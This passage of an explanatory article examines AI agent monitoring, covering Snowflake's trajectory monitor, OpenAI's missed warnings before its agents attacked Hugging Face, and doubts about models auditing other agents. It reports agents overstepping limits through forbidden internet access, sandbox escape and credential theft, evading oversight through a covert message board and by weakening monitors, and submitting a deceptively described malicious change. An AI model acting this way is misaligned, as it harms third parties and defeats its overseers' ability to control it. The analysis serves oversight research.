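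In a second trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a rogue agent that had terminated a process for everyone using a shared workspace. The other two were ordinary development work that resembled network scanning. Snowflake now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. Snowflake doesn't report how many of these flags are correct. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, there would be about two a day, and precision at 36 flags would be around 5% if both were caught.

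Snowflake is describing a product it is preparing to sell, and outsiders can't check its account. It looked for missed cases by having three other models review every trace and sending disagreements to people, but this would not have caught a case that all the models judged harmless. Still, the trial with security testers makes it plausible that knowing what somebody had authorised is useful.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

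A correct alarm can also fail to change anything. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had several warnings before July's attack:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
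| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package repository, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI shut down that copy, fixed some weaknesses and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |

The June alert was correct, and responders discovered that agents were using the repository as a message board. The report doesn't explain why they let the run continue. Some scanning is normal in a hacking evaluation, which may have made the alert look less serious. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realize that the board existed or how significant the agents' messages were. Connecting the May sighting with the June alert might have changed that, but judging a single run, however well, would not have connected the two.

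OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that, because an earlier response might still have been too weak to stop the breach. The delay also put the monitoring at risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents inside OpenAI's systems were later able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

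OpenAI says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since agents were breaking out of their sandboxes by 9 July and wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail when it made this claim, and it doesn't say how many harmless runs would also have triggered a page.

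A page would also have helped only if it had led to a different decision from the one in June. OpenAI now expects the people paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. These changes directly address the June failure, but they are workable only if severe alerts are rare and usually right. They also don't help when the monitor rates a case's severity too low, as in the two October episodes in which agents weakened a monitor without triggering a page.

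### Can a model's reading of the record be trusted?

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the attack, used models to analyse other agents' records, and the models' analysis ran to over a thousand pages. One model overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors, although no human team could have read as much material in the time available.

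The models' analyses also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent they described. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocuous description. One model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second model's analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

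In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) quotes Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Kahn argues that these flaws cast doubt on OpenAI's plan to have models monitor other models' reasoning, and thinks strict permissions and network monitoring are more sensible.

The comparison is only partly fair, because reconstructing how 1,200 agents interacted over several days is much harder than deciding whether one run needs a closer look, and a monitor can be useful even if its explanation is poor. But a monitor should not be biased towards charitable readings, because an agent that oversteps often has a justification. To counter this bias, the auditor could judge the request and the actions before reading the agent's reasons. Those reasons could then add to the suspicion but not remove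 it.

The claim about an early page also applies only to the models that took part in the July attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so the company would have to test the monitor again on each new model before relying on the same warning time.
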